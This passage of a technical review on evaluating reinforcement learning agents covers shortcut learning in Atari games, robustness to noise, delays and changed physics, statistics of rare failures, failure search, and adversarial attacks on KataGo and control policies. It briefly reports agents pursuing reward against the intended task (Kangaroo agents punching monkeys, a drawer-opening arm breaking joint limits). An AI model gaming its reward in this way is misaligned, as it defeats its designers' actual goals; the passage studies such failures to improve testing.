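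People had other advantages too. They always played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, and they could learn during the test, while the frozen policies could not. They may also have known what had changed, since the instruction screen for Freeway includes the sentence "All cars are stopped." The estimates are also rough, because only eight or nine people played each game. The intervals for the two versions overlap in 9 of the 15 games, though this is a crude check because the same people played both. These problems make the human gains hard to interpret, but they don't explain why an agent's score in Freeway falls from 31 to 8 when the traffic stops.

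### Whether an easier game is better evidence

An agent that does worse on a harder version of its task may have learned a shortcut, but a policy that had learned the right rule might also do worse because the task is harder. Blüml and colleagues therefore favour simplified games, where added difficulty can't explain a drop in performance. For example, a Pong agent that had learned to follow the ball should still play well against an opponent that stands still.

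A third explanation may still be right: a game that is easy for people can produce screens unlike any in the agent's training data, and a network's output on unfamiliar screens can be erratic even if it learned the right cue. Breakout gives some evidence on this. PPO kept its score when all the blocks turned red (391 before, 413 after), but its score collapsed when the paddle and ball turned red. The blocks cover far more of the screen, so the amount of visual change can't explain the collapse. The collapse also doesn't show that PPO was following the wrong object, because the agent sees the game in shades of grey and may have followed the ball correctly while recognising it by its brightness.

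In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but the original game also gives points for punching monkeys, and the agents learned to prioritize fighting over the rescue. Removing the monkeys eliminated their main source of points. The agents had learned to do what the reward encouraged, which was not what the test measured.

Pong is the clearest case of a shortcut, because every object looks the same and only the relation between them changes. Even there, a more direct test would be to hold the ball in place, move the opponent's paddle and see whether the agent's action changes. The drops in HackAtari probably have several causes, and the scores do not establish that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The cause hardly matters for reading a benchmark result, since the nominal score did not reveal the problem in any of these cases, but it is very important for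 repairing the agent. Training with varied colours might well fix the Breakout agent, but it would leave the Pong agent's shortcut intact.

Several of the same researchers have since repeated the test with different software. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets them change things that memory edits can't reach, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. They trained PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games, with three seeds, and tested it on modified versions. Its performance dropped on most of them, including simplified ones. This makes it less likely that the original drops were a side effect of editing the console's memory, though it isn't an independent replication because the researchers overlap. Delfosse and colleagues also concede that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes comparisons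 ambiguous, and they recommend reporting the different kinds of change separately. Researchers now also use HackAtari to test new methods. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original games, with five seeds each, and evaluates them on HackAtari's variants.

### Earlier attempts to break the regularities

Researchers had already addressed a cruder regularity in Atari games, the determinism of the emulator. Because the same actions from the same start always produce the same game, a policy can score well by replaying a memorised sequence without responding to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2018) recommended sticky actions, where the environment repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 0.25 instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence soon goes wrong under this rule. Blüml and colleagues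 used sticky actions in both training and testing, but their agents still failed. Random repeats of the agent's own actions do not stop Pong's opponent from following the ball.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of agents fights small battles, had a similar weakness. Ellis and colleagues showed in 2022 that policies whose only input was the current time step could win a fair share of battles in many of its scenarios. Their replacement benchmark, SMACv2, generates battles with random unit types and starting positions and tests agents on battles they haven't seen before, so a fixed sequence of moves is much less useful.

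Other researchers borrowed the separation of training and test data from supervised learning. CoinRun, a platform game from 2018, generates its levels automatically, so a researcher can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. The difference measures how much the agent has overfitted:

gap = average J over training levels − average J over unseen levels.

Cobbe and colleagues, who created CoinRun, found that agents performed worse on unseen levels than on training levels, even with thousands of training levels. In 2020 they extended the design to 16 games in the Procgen benchmark.

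A small gap between performance on training and unseen levels is good evidence that an agent hasn't merely memorised its levels, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that works on all of them. CoinRun's standard levels all put the coin at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Unseen levels from the same generator could not have exposed this, because the coin is at the far right in those too. *When Listening Becomes Easier* similarly argues that more training data helps robots only if it contains the relevant variation.

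Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied physical parameters instead of levels. They built three versions of each of six control tasks. The first kept the default parameters, the second drew them from a moderate range around the defaults, and the third drew them from more extreme values. In cart-pole, for example, the default pushing force is 10 and the moderate range is 5 to 15. The researchers trained and tested agents on every pairing of versions and summarised the success rates in three numbers. "Default" means training and testing on the fixed version, "interpolation" means training and testing on the moderate range, and "extrapolation" combines three pairings in which the test conditions go beyond the training conditions.

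With a simple network, PPO had success rates of 78%, 71% and 48%, and A2C, another standard algorithm, had 78%, 77% and 64%. Packer and colleagues also tested two methods designed for varied environments. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the worst results, and RL² uses a network with memory to adapt to the environment it is in. EPOpt raised PPO's success rates to 85%, 85% and 59%, but combined with A2C it mostly failed to learn even the default tasks. RL² was also hard to train. The researchers concluded that the standard algorithms generalised better overall.

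They chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on one fixed version would struggle, so their results are weaker evidence of how badly such a policy typically fails. The more informative result is that training on varied parameters was often enough to produce agents that could handle similar variation. One exception was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where PPO succeeded in 86% of episodes on the fixed version but in only 40% when it trained and tested on the moderate range.

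## How scores fall under noise, delay and changed physics

Besides physical properties such as pole length and pushing force, a deployed agent's performance depends on its sensors, its motors and the time signals take to travel between them. Standard environments usually give the agent the exact state and carry out each action exactly and immediately.

### Where a disturbance can enter

At each step, a sensor measures the state, the policy chooses an action, a motor carries it out, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. Chen and colleagues sort disturbances by where they enter this loop. In the table, s is the true state, o the observation, a the action the policy chose, and r the reward. A tilde marks a disturbed quantity. Most examples come from tests on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, which makes a decision every 8 milliseconds.

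| Entry point | Simple formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | õₜ = sₜ + noise | Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
| Action | ãₜ = aₜ + b | Every motor command is too high by 0.05 |
| Dynamics | sₜ₊₁ ~ P_θ(· given sₜ, aₜ), with θ changed | Motors have 80% of their normal strength |
| Reward | r̃ₜ = rₜ + noise | The feedback used for learning is inaccurate |
| Timing | ãₜ = aₜ₋d | Actions arrive 16 milliseconds late, so d = 2 |
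| Appearance or meaning | oₜ ~ O_z(· given sₜ), or the goal g becomes g + Δ | The camera image blurs, or the goal moves by 0.25 metres |

Reward disturbances need a different kind of test, because a frozen policy doesn't use the reward. Chen and colleagues corrupted the reward during training, then tested the finished policies without disturbances.

Disturbances of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Random noise that changes at every step partly cancels out over an episode, whereas a constant offset always pushes in the same direction. An adversary can do more harm than random noise by choosing values from the same range. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 60 tasks and built-in disturbances, used a language model to choose false observations for an agent controlling a four-legged robot. These lowered the agent's score more than random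 noise from the same range did.

### Why a short delay matters

An invented example shows how a delay can ruin a good controller. The controller has to bring an error x to zero, and each action adds to the error:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + aₜ, with aₜ = −k xₜ.

Suppose a controller subtracts k times the current error x at each step, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k xₜ. With k = 1, a single action removes the whole error. With k = 0.5, removing it takes longer, so a test without delay would favour k = 1. If each action arrives one step late, the error instead follows xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − k xₜ₋₁. Starting from an error of 1, the controller with k = 1 then oscillates indefinitely (1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …) because it keeps correcting errors that have already changed. The controller with k = 0.5 still settles (1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0, …).

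In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) measured a similar trade-off on a simulated chemical reactor. They compared four deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) with LQI, a classical controller calculated from a model of the system. TD-MPC2 responded fastest, with a rise time of 0.6 seconds, but tolerated only 0.7 seconds of extra delay before the system became unstable. LQI had a rise time of 3.9 seconds and tolerated 1.7 seconds of extra delay. The other three fell in between, and the faster they responded, the less delay they tolerated.

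On the next task, with two masses joined by a spring, the classical controller LQI was the fastest and tolerated the least delay. The earlier result therefore doesn't simply reflect a difference between learned and classical control.

### Training for disturbances

The most common remedy is domain randomisation, which draws the environment's parameters at random for each training episode. It looks for a policy π with the highest average return over a chosen distribution D of conditions:

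maximise over π: E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from D.

For simulated walking and running robots, Chen and colleagues drew gravity, body proportions and motor strength from between 90% and 110% of their normal values. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS*, a suite of six robot tasks for testing robustness, that maximising the average score across such conditions doesn't optimise the worst case. A policy that scores 100 in nine conditions and 0 in a tenth has a higher average than one that scores 85 in all ten.

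Adversarial training addresses the worst case more directly. It adds a second learner, the adversary ν, which gains whatever the agent loses:

maximise over π the minimum over ν of J(π, ν).

In RARL, the adversary pushes the robot, for example with a force of up to 5 newtons on Hopper's foot. In ATLA, it falsifies the agent's observations within a set limit. The agent and adversary take turns training, so the adversary keeps adapting to weaknesses in the current policy. According to Zouitine and colleagues, the training can settle on a pair of strategies that doesn't solve the max-min problem.

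Worst-case value updates leave the training data alone and change how the agent estimates the value of its actions. Instead of assuming one law of motion P, the agent considers a set of plausible laws 𝒫 and uses the least favourable:

V(s) = maxₐ min over P in 𝒫 of E[r + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that one action leads to a value of 10 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise, while another always gives 8. An ordinary agent takes the first, which is worth 9 on average. If the set allows the first action's probability of failure to rise to 0.3, its worst-case value is 7, and the agent takes the second.

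### Robust and standard methods compared

Studies of such methods have usually used different tasks and disturbances. To compare the methods, Chen and colleagues collected 23 algorithms in RobustRLlib: 6 standard ones, 15 designed for robustness and 2 for both robustness and safety. The study covers 273 perturbation configurations, each a specific disturbance at a specific strength. In most tests, the researchers trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per condition. The episodes were paired, so every policy faced the same random draws.

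The main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 configurations in locomotion, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. Each task's scores are scaled so that 0 is usually the return of a random policy and 100 that of a strong reference policy. The configurations fall into four difficulty levels, which for the walking and running robots are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in gravity, body proportions or motor strength.

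Robust methods led standard ones by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the hardest, and the scores of both groups fell as the disturbances grew. Part of the lead at the mildest level may arise because DR-SAC, the version of domain randomisation in this comparison, trained on the same 10% range that defines that level for those robots. The ATLA methods also trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO, the algorithm they build on. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because it matches the original ATLA experiments.

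Some of the lead also comes from the choice of underlying algorithm, so it is fairer to compare each robust method with the standard algorithm it modifies. Among methods that learn by interacting with the environment, those that change the learning procedure gained 5.5 points on average (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 8.3), and those that disturb the training environment gained 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6).

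Gains were smaller in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. One family of offline methods trains a model to generate possible futures and learns from those. It beat the average of the six standard algorithms by 9.8 points, but it beat IQL, the algorithm it builds on, by only 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9). Most of its apparent advantage therefore came from building on a good algorithm. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may contain too little experience relevant to the disturbances.

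### Disturbances met in training or only afterwards

A falling score can mean that the agent was unprepared, or that the condition is hard for any agent. With J(trained in, tested in) from the grid of training and test conditions, the loss in a disturbed condition c splits into two parts:

J(nominal, nominal) − J(nominal, c) = [J(nominal, nominal) − J(c, c)] + [J(c, c) − J(nominal, c)].

The first bracket is the score an agent still loses when it trains with the disturbance. The second is the extra score it loses when it encounters the disturbance only in testing. Better training can reduce the second, but part of the first may be unavoidable if a sensor is too noisy to show where a leg is.

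Gu and colleagues tested both situations with PPO on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. Performance fell as the noise grew, especially quickly when the agent had trained without noise. Much of the loss was therefore due to the agent's unfamiliarity with noise.

When an agent trains and tests under the same disturbance, its score doesn't show how the policy would handle a new one. Gu and colleagues ran several of their tests of robust algorithms this way.

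### What a method's target predicts

Designers usually present a robust method as a defence against a particular disturbance. Chen and colleagues checked how useful that label is by testing 14 robust and 2 standard methods on Hopper, one disturbance at a time. Among online methods, DR-SAC, which targets changed dynamics, ranked first under both changed dynamics and delayed actions. ATLA-SA-PPO, which targets false observations, ranked first under both disturbed observations and disturbed actions. Among offline methods, the best performer varied with the disturbance.

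Both online leaders did best on the disturbance they were designed for, so the labels were somewhat informative. But the labels did not predict the leaders' additional strengths, and they are an even weaker guide to performance on other tasks. The ranking could also change with the form of a disturbance, since random noise and deliberate attacks can share the same entry point.

*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similarly large differences between algorithms when simulated robot hands played the piano. With noise added to the actions or the rewards, SAC, a standard algorithm, was one of the two that held up best, while EPPO, a modified version of PPO, did worst.

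### Several disturbances at once

A real robot may have worn motors, noisy sensors and delayed commands at the same time. Chen and colleagues therefore combined disturbances, using ranges adapted from earlier robotics projects. They tested their strongest online method, ATLA-SA-PPO, and their strongest offline method, RORL, which learns to give similar outputs for similar observations. They ran both on Hopper and on Pusher, where a robot arm pushes an object to a goal. The combination lowered scores more than any single disturbance, and both methods scored less than half of what they had without disturbances.

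On Hopper, delays of one or two decisions (8 to 16 milliseconds) reduced the score by about two-thirds. A late correction can make a balancing robot fall, which ends the episode, while an arm pushing an object may only move less efficiently. On Pusher, moving the goal by 0.25 metres reduced the score by about a quarter.

Changed dynamics did the most damage on both tasks, but this doesn't show that they generally do. On Pusher, the resistance of the joints ranged from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value, a far more extreme change than the shift in the goal. In piano playing, Xu and colleagues found that disturbing the actions or the starting position of the hands harmed PPO most, while changes to gravity and friction generally did less harm. Hitting the right key at the right moment probably depends more on precise movement than on the exact weight of a hand.

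The amount an image changes can be an equally poor guide to how much performance falls. Chen and colleagues also tested a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest levels of disturbance, the model kept 95% of its nominal performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur. By the researchers' measure, brightness changed the images seven times as much as blur but barely reduced performance. This may be because blur removes the fine detail needed to place the battery. The result comes from a single model, and the score measured how closely the model followed recorded demonstrations.

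### High scores with broken limits

Return can also omit factors that matter when an agent is deployed. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer and recorded a cost whenever its joints approached or exceeded their limits. Under disturbances beyond its training ranges, DR-PPO, a domain-randomised version of PPO, opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded the allowed joint cost in every episode.

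SPiDR-PPO, which also trains on randomised conditions but learns to keep the cost within a budget, had the same success rate and stayed within the budget in 84% of episodes. The difference is unsurprising, since DR-PPO's objective didn't include the cost, but it shows how little one can learn from a success rate about how a robot achieves its goal. The researchers used three training runs per method here, with 128 episodes per condition, so the exact percentages are less certain than the contrast between them.

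The same gap appeared in a simulated humanoid. The two policies with the highest walking scores survived only about a quarter of the episodes in which commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late. The walking score was the average return over five disturbed conditions, only one of which was a delay, so it mostly reflected how the robot coped with the other four.

### When rankings change

Someone choosing an algorithm may accept lower scores as long as the best algorithm stays the best. Agyei and colleagues tested whether it does on several systems, using the same cost function for all five controllers. The table shows the total squared distance between the target and the system's response. Lower values are better, and comparisons are meaningful within each row.

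| Test | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two masses and a spring, undisturbed | 6.04 | 7.92 | 8.56 | 7.13 | 7.58 |
| The same, with noise and outside forces | 6.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Underwater vehicle, undisturbed | 15.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, in a combined stress test | Unstable | 4.82 | 3.74 | 4.57 | 3.73 |
| Quadrotor drone, simulated | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 2.32 | 1.52 |
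| Quadrotor drone, real | 1.60 | 2.06 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

On the spring system, the ranking by squared error is the same with and without disturbance, although the paper describes a "dramatic shift in performance rankings". The ranking does change on other measures, such as the smoothness of the control signal, where DDPG fell from third to last and PPO rose from fourth to second. This matters because jerky control can wear out motors, but it is a narrower finding than a general change in ranking.

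The underwater vehicle is a better example. With moderate noise and outside forces, the controllers kept their original ranking. In the stress test, the researchers combined rudder limits, an error in the vehicle model, an outside force and sensor noise, and required a larger turn. DDPG fell from second place to last among the learned controllers, and TD-MPC2 rose from last place to level with TD3.

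LQI became unstable because it kept accumulating error while the rudder was at its limit. This problem is called windup, and engineers have standard corrections for it, so the test doesn't show that learned controllers would beat a classical controller that uses one.

For the drone, the researchers trained the learned controllers in a simple simulation of its vertical motion, then tested all the controllers on the real drone. LQI had the lowest error both in simulation and on the real drone. PPO moved from last to third, and its error was lower on the real drone than in simulation, while every other controller's error rose. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The table gives one value per controller and no measure of spread, so a difference as small as 1.18 against 1.20 can't support a ranking.

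### Whether robustness costs nominal performance

An agent designed for bad conditions may do worse in good ones. The worst-case update in the earlier example chooses an action worth 8 over one worth 9, which is a mistake if the probability of failure really is 0.1. The controller with k = 0.5 tolerates a delay but is slower when there is none.

Harder training conditions have helped some algorithms and hurt others. In Packer and colleagues' experiments, training on the worst episodes helped PPO even on the default tasks but mostly stopped A2C from learning them. Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms designed to respect safety limits, CRPO and PCRPO, on a simulated walking robot. When they disturbed the actions or the safety feedback, CRPO's performance quickly fell, while PCRPO scored higher than it did without the disturbance. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance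 in training may improve performance overall.

RobustRLlib gives little sign that robust methods greatly reduce average performance. Their lead was greatest at the mildest level, where they would be expected to do relatively badly if they generally sacrificed performance near the nominal case. The overlap with DR-SAC's training range weakens this argument. On the drawer task, SPiDR-PPO stayed within the joint limits far more often than DR-PPO, with no loss in success rate.

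Caution does reduce accuracy in the underwater vehicle, although Agyei and colleagues did not train any of its controllers specifically for robustness. In the stress test, PPO's largest rudder command was 8.58, compared with about 20 for DDPG and TD3. This caution gave PPO a larger safety margin, and it tolerated the most additional delay, but it followed the target less accurately than TD3, as it had in the undisturbed test.

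The trade-off is hardest to avoid when a policy must act the same way in every condition. A controller that can't detect whether its actions arrive late must use one value of k for both cases. One with a memory of recent observations and actions could detect the delay and use k = 1 only when there is none. ATLA-SA-PPO has such a memory, covering 100 steps and meant to help it infer persistent disturbances. It also has a penalty for changing its actions sharply when observations change slightly, so its results don't show how much the memory contributed.

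## Rare failures hidden by an average

The results of the tests under noise and delay were mostly averages over episodes, which can hide rare failures. Suppose a cart-pole agent keeps the pole up for all 500 steps in 98% of its episodes and drops it after 10 steps in the other 2%. Its average return is about 490, the same as if it always dropped the pole at step 490. An interquartile mean over episodes would leave out the early falls entirely, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. A short test of 20 episodes also has a two-in-three chance of containing no early falls.

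### How little a clean test proves

Suppose a policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. It gets through n episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A researcher who has seen n clean episodes can work out how large p could be before that result became surprising. With the usual threshold of 5%,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a policy completes 30 test episodes without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 1 − 0.905 = 0.095, or 9.5%. A policy with that failure rate would still complete all 30 episodes without failing about one time in twenty.

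A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The equation then becomes −np ≈ −3, or

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 30 episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 10%. The bound falls to about 3% after 100 such episodes and 0.3% after 1,000. Chen and colleagues mostly used 20 episodes per condition, which may be enough to estimate an average return, but 20 episodes without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 14% at the same confidence level.

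The bound applies only to the conditions tested, in the proportions sampled. Even a test that includes delays may provide little information about the longest ones. Suppose the longest delay occurs in 5% of episodes, and the agent fails in all of those episodes and in no others. The overall failure rate is then 5%, which is below the bound of 9.5%, and a test of 30 episodes has a 21% chance of never including that delay.

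The episodes also have to be independent. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic and every episode starts from the same state, all 30 episodes will be identical.

Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car must therefore cause fewer than one accident per 100 million miles, and by the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 300 million accident-free miles.

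They found the same difficulty with agents trained to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing even one fall, whereas training had taken fewer than 300,000.

### The average over the worst levels

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is an average restricted to the worst cases. Suppose an agent has been through N levels, and s₍₁₎ ≤ s₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ s₍N₎ are its success rates in order from worst to best. For a chosen share α of the levels,

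CVaR_α = (1/k) Σ s₍ᵢ₎, summed over i = 1 to k, where k = αN.

With α = 100%, this is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks, it approaches the success rate on the worst level. The table shows two invented agents with the same mean.

| Agent | Success rates on eight levels | Mean | CVaR over the worst 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

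CVaR over levels detects failures that cluster on particular levels but misses those spread evenly across levels. For example, an agent that fails in 2% of episodes on every level has a CVaR of 0.98, the same as its mean. Researchers can study evenly spread failures by ranking individual episodes by return instead.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) builds a test protocol around CVaR for unsupervised environment design, a group of methods that automatically choose an agent's training levels. Researchers usually test the resulting agents on a few hand-designed levels, which Rutherford and colleagues consider arbitrary. Their protocol instead samples 10,000 random solvable levels (ones where the agent can reach the goal) and runs the frozen policy for 10 episodes on each. It then ranks the levels by success rate, reruns the policy on the worst α%, and averages the success rates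 from the new episodes. They do this separately for each training run.

The levels need to be solvable. Every agent scores zero on an impossible level, so a tail full of them would make all agents look equally bad.

In one of the researchers' tests, a simulated robot uses laser distance readings to find its way through a map. All the training methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels. But on the worst levels, the researchers' method, which trains agents on levels they solve sometimes but not always, did better than the established alternatives over a wide range of α. On Minigrid, a set of grid mazes, most methods scored about the same on the hand-designed levels, but the researchers' method was again clearly ahead on the worst random levels.

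Each method's CVaR is calculated from its own worst levels, so two agents with the same CVaR may fail on quite different levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared the methods level by level. CVaR also covers only levels that the generator can produce, so on CoinRun's standard levels this protocol would have missed the trouble agents had when the coin was moved.

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, used the protocol with ten training runs per method. Their method treats training as a game between the agent and an adversary that chooses levels. One version, which favours levels with high regret (the gap between the best possible return and the agent's), led by a wide margin on Minigrid's worst levels. On two other benchmarks, XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, the results on the worst levels roughly matched the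 ordinary ones. Evaluating agents on the worst levels therefore doesn't always change the comparison between methods, but it is hard to know whether it will without running the evaluation.

### Bad luck that looks like a bad level

The worst levels need to be run a second time because scoring them on the same episodes used to pick them makes the agent look worse than it is. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) show this in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, a benchmark of simulated four-legged robots. They simulated four episodes on each of 2,000 levels, all with a true success rate of 0.5. The worst quarter should therefore also have scored 0.5, but it scored 0.19 when they ranked and scored the levels on the same episodes.

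If the agent has an even chance of success in each of four episodes per level, it will fail all four on about 1/16 of the levels (125) and succeed exactly once on about 1/4 (500). The 500 lowest-ranked levels are therefore ones where the agent was unlucky. Of these, 125 have a score of 0 and 375 have a score of 0.25, so their average is 0.19.

Cross-fitting removes this effect by running every level in two independent sets of episodes, ranking the levels on one set and scoring the worst quarter on the other. It then swaps the sets and averages the two scores. In the simulation this gave 0.49, a difference from the true value that chance could explain. The naive method therefore understates robustness, and does so more when there are fewer episodes per level.

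Cross-fitting can err in the other direction, making the score too high. If some levels really are harder, a ranking based on four episodes will miss some of the hardest and include easier ones in their place. The selected levels then have a higher true average than the actual worst quarter. On average, the naive score is too low and the cross-fitted score is too high, so the true CVaR lies between them. The gap shrinks with more episodes per level. The second run in the protocol of Rutherford and colleagues is biased upward for the same reason, but the bias should be smaller because the ranking uses 10 episodes.

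The gap between average and worst-case success differed between two robots. On the Unitree Go1, agents trained by domain randomisation succeeded in 34.9% of episodes on fairly easy random terrain, and in 27.4% on the worst quarter of those levels. On the W01-TEK, agents trained the same way succeeded in 84.5% of episodes overall and 84.6% on the worst quarter. A true CVaR can't be higher than the mean, so the ranking evidently identified almost no consistently harder levels. The W01-TEK agents also failed in about 13% of episodes on flat ground, so most of their failures probably had little to do with the terrain.

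### Searching for failures

When failures are rare, an agent does well in nearly all randomly sampled episodes. Researchers can instead search for the cases where it fails. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, applies this approach to agents that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Such agents had recently reached human-level average performance. The researchers optimised the maze structure to make the agents fail, and found some surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents didn't reach the goal. The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with very different network architectures, so they were unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

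Uesato and colleagues searched for failures in two simulators. They looked for track shapes on which an agent driving a car hits a wall, and for starting postures from which an agent fails to keep a humanoid standing.

The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting conditions lead to failure. A finished agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes supplies almost no examples to learn from, so they trained the predictor on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed far more often. To search for failures, they drew a batch of starting conditions from the environment's usual distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed.

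Across five agents per task, finding a crash took a median of 5 episodes instead of 1,000 with random testing, and finding a fall took 33 instead of 110,000. The reported median reductions were 198-fold for crashes and 3,100-fold for falls. On the humanoid, a search that would have taken 77 hours with random testing took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also tried rerunning the starting postures that caused falls in training, which takes less computation. This search usually found a fall much sooner than random testing. For one agent, however, it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those postures but still fell from others. Similarly, the predictor helps only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions.

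### From a found failure to a failure rate

A search that concentrates on difficult cases produces far more failures than normal use would, so the share of failed episodes is not an estimate of the failure rate. Importance weighting corrects for this. If a starting condition x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the search, each failure from x counts p(x)/q(x) times:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ Cₜ · p(xₜ)/q(xₜ),

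where Cₜ is 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose 1% of starting postures are difficult, and the agent falls from 10% of those and never from the others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%, so 1,000 ordinary episodes would contain one fall on average. If the tester instead uses difficult postures in half of 1,000 episodes, about 50 will end in a fall. The tester then weights each fall by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which gives the same failure rate, 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, but based on about 50 falls instead of one.

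With this kind of weighting, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 under random testing. In driving, they needed 750 instead of 11,000. These 34-fold and 14-fold savings are much smaller than the savings in finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first. If the predictor wrongly rates some dangerous postures as safe, the tester will seldom try them, and the estimate will usually be too low.

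The researchers then compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 still had no recorded failure, so the test could not show which of them was most reliable. The weighted method selected a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would typically have selected.

### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

An opponent in a game can search for failures too. KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than human professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is superhuman.

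The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins by drawing KataGo into forming a ring of connected stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo responds to the danger too late and loses the whole group. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and a human expert learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself. An opponent that plays well in general has little reason to try this strategy, so the training games probably contained too few examples for KataGo to learn the right response. Ordinary opponents also had little reason to try it, so KataGo's record against them did not reveal the problem.

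Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to add hand-made positions based on the attack to KataGo's training. The second was to alternate between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them. The third was to train a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were further variations on the ring.

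A defence can look much better than it is if researchers test it only against the attack that inspired it. They have to search for new attacks after each change to the agent.

### False observations

Other attacks falsify what the agent observes without changing the game. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested three such attacks. Each uses the policy network's gradients to find the small changes to an observation that will do the most damage. FGSM makes one change in the most harmful direction, PGD builds up the change over ten smaller steps, and JSMA alters only the few features with the most influence.

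The researchers used DQN, PPO and SAC to train six agents, three to land a spacecraft in LunarLander and three to drive in traffic in Highway. They ran 600 episodes for each of 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, or 115,200 episodes in total. The table shows the results without any defence. Each score is the agent's average return over attack strengths from 0 to 0.05, divided by its return without attack, so 1 means no loss.

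| Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Relying on a single attack to test an agent is risky. On LunarLander, SAC lost almost nothing under FGSM but 41% under PGD. Against DQN, FGSM did more damage than PGD, even though FGSM takes only one step and PGD refines its changes.

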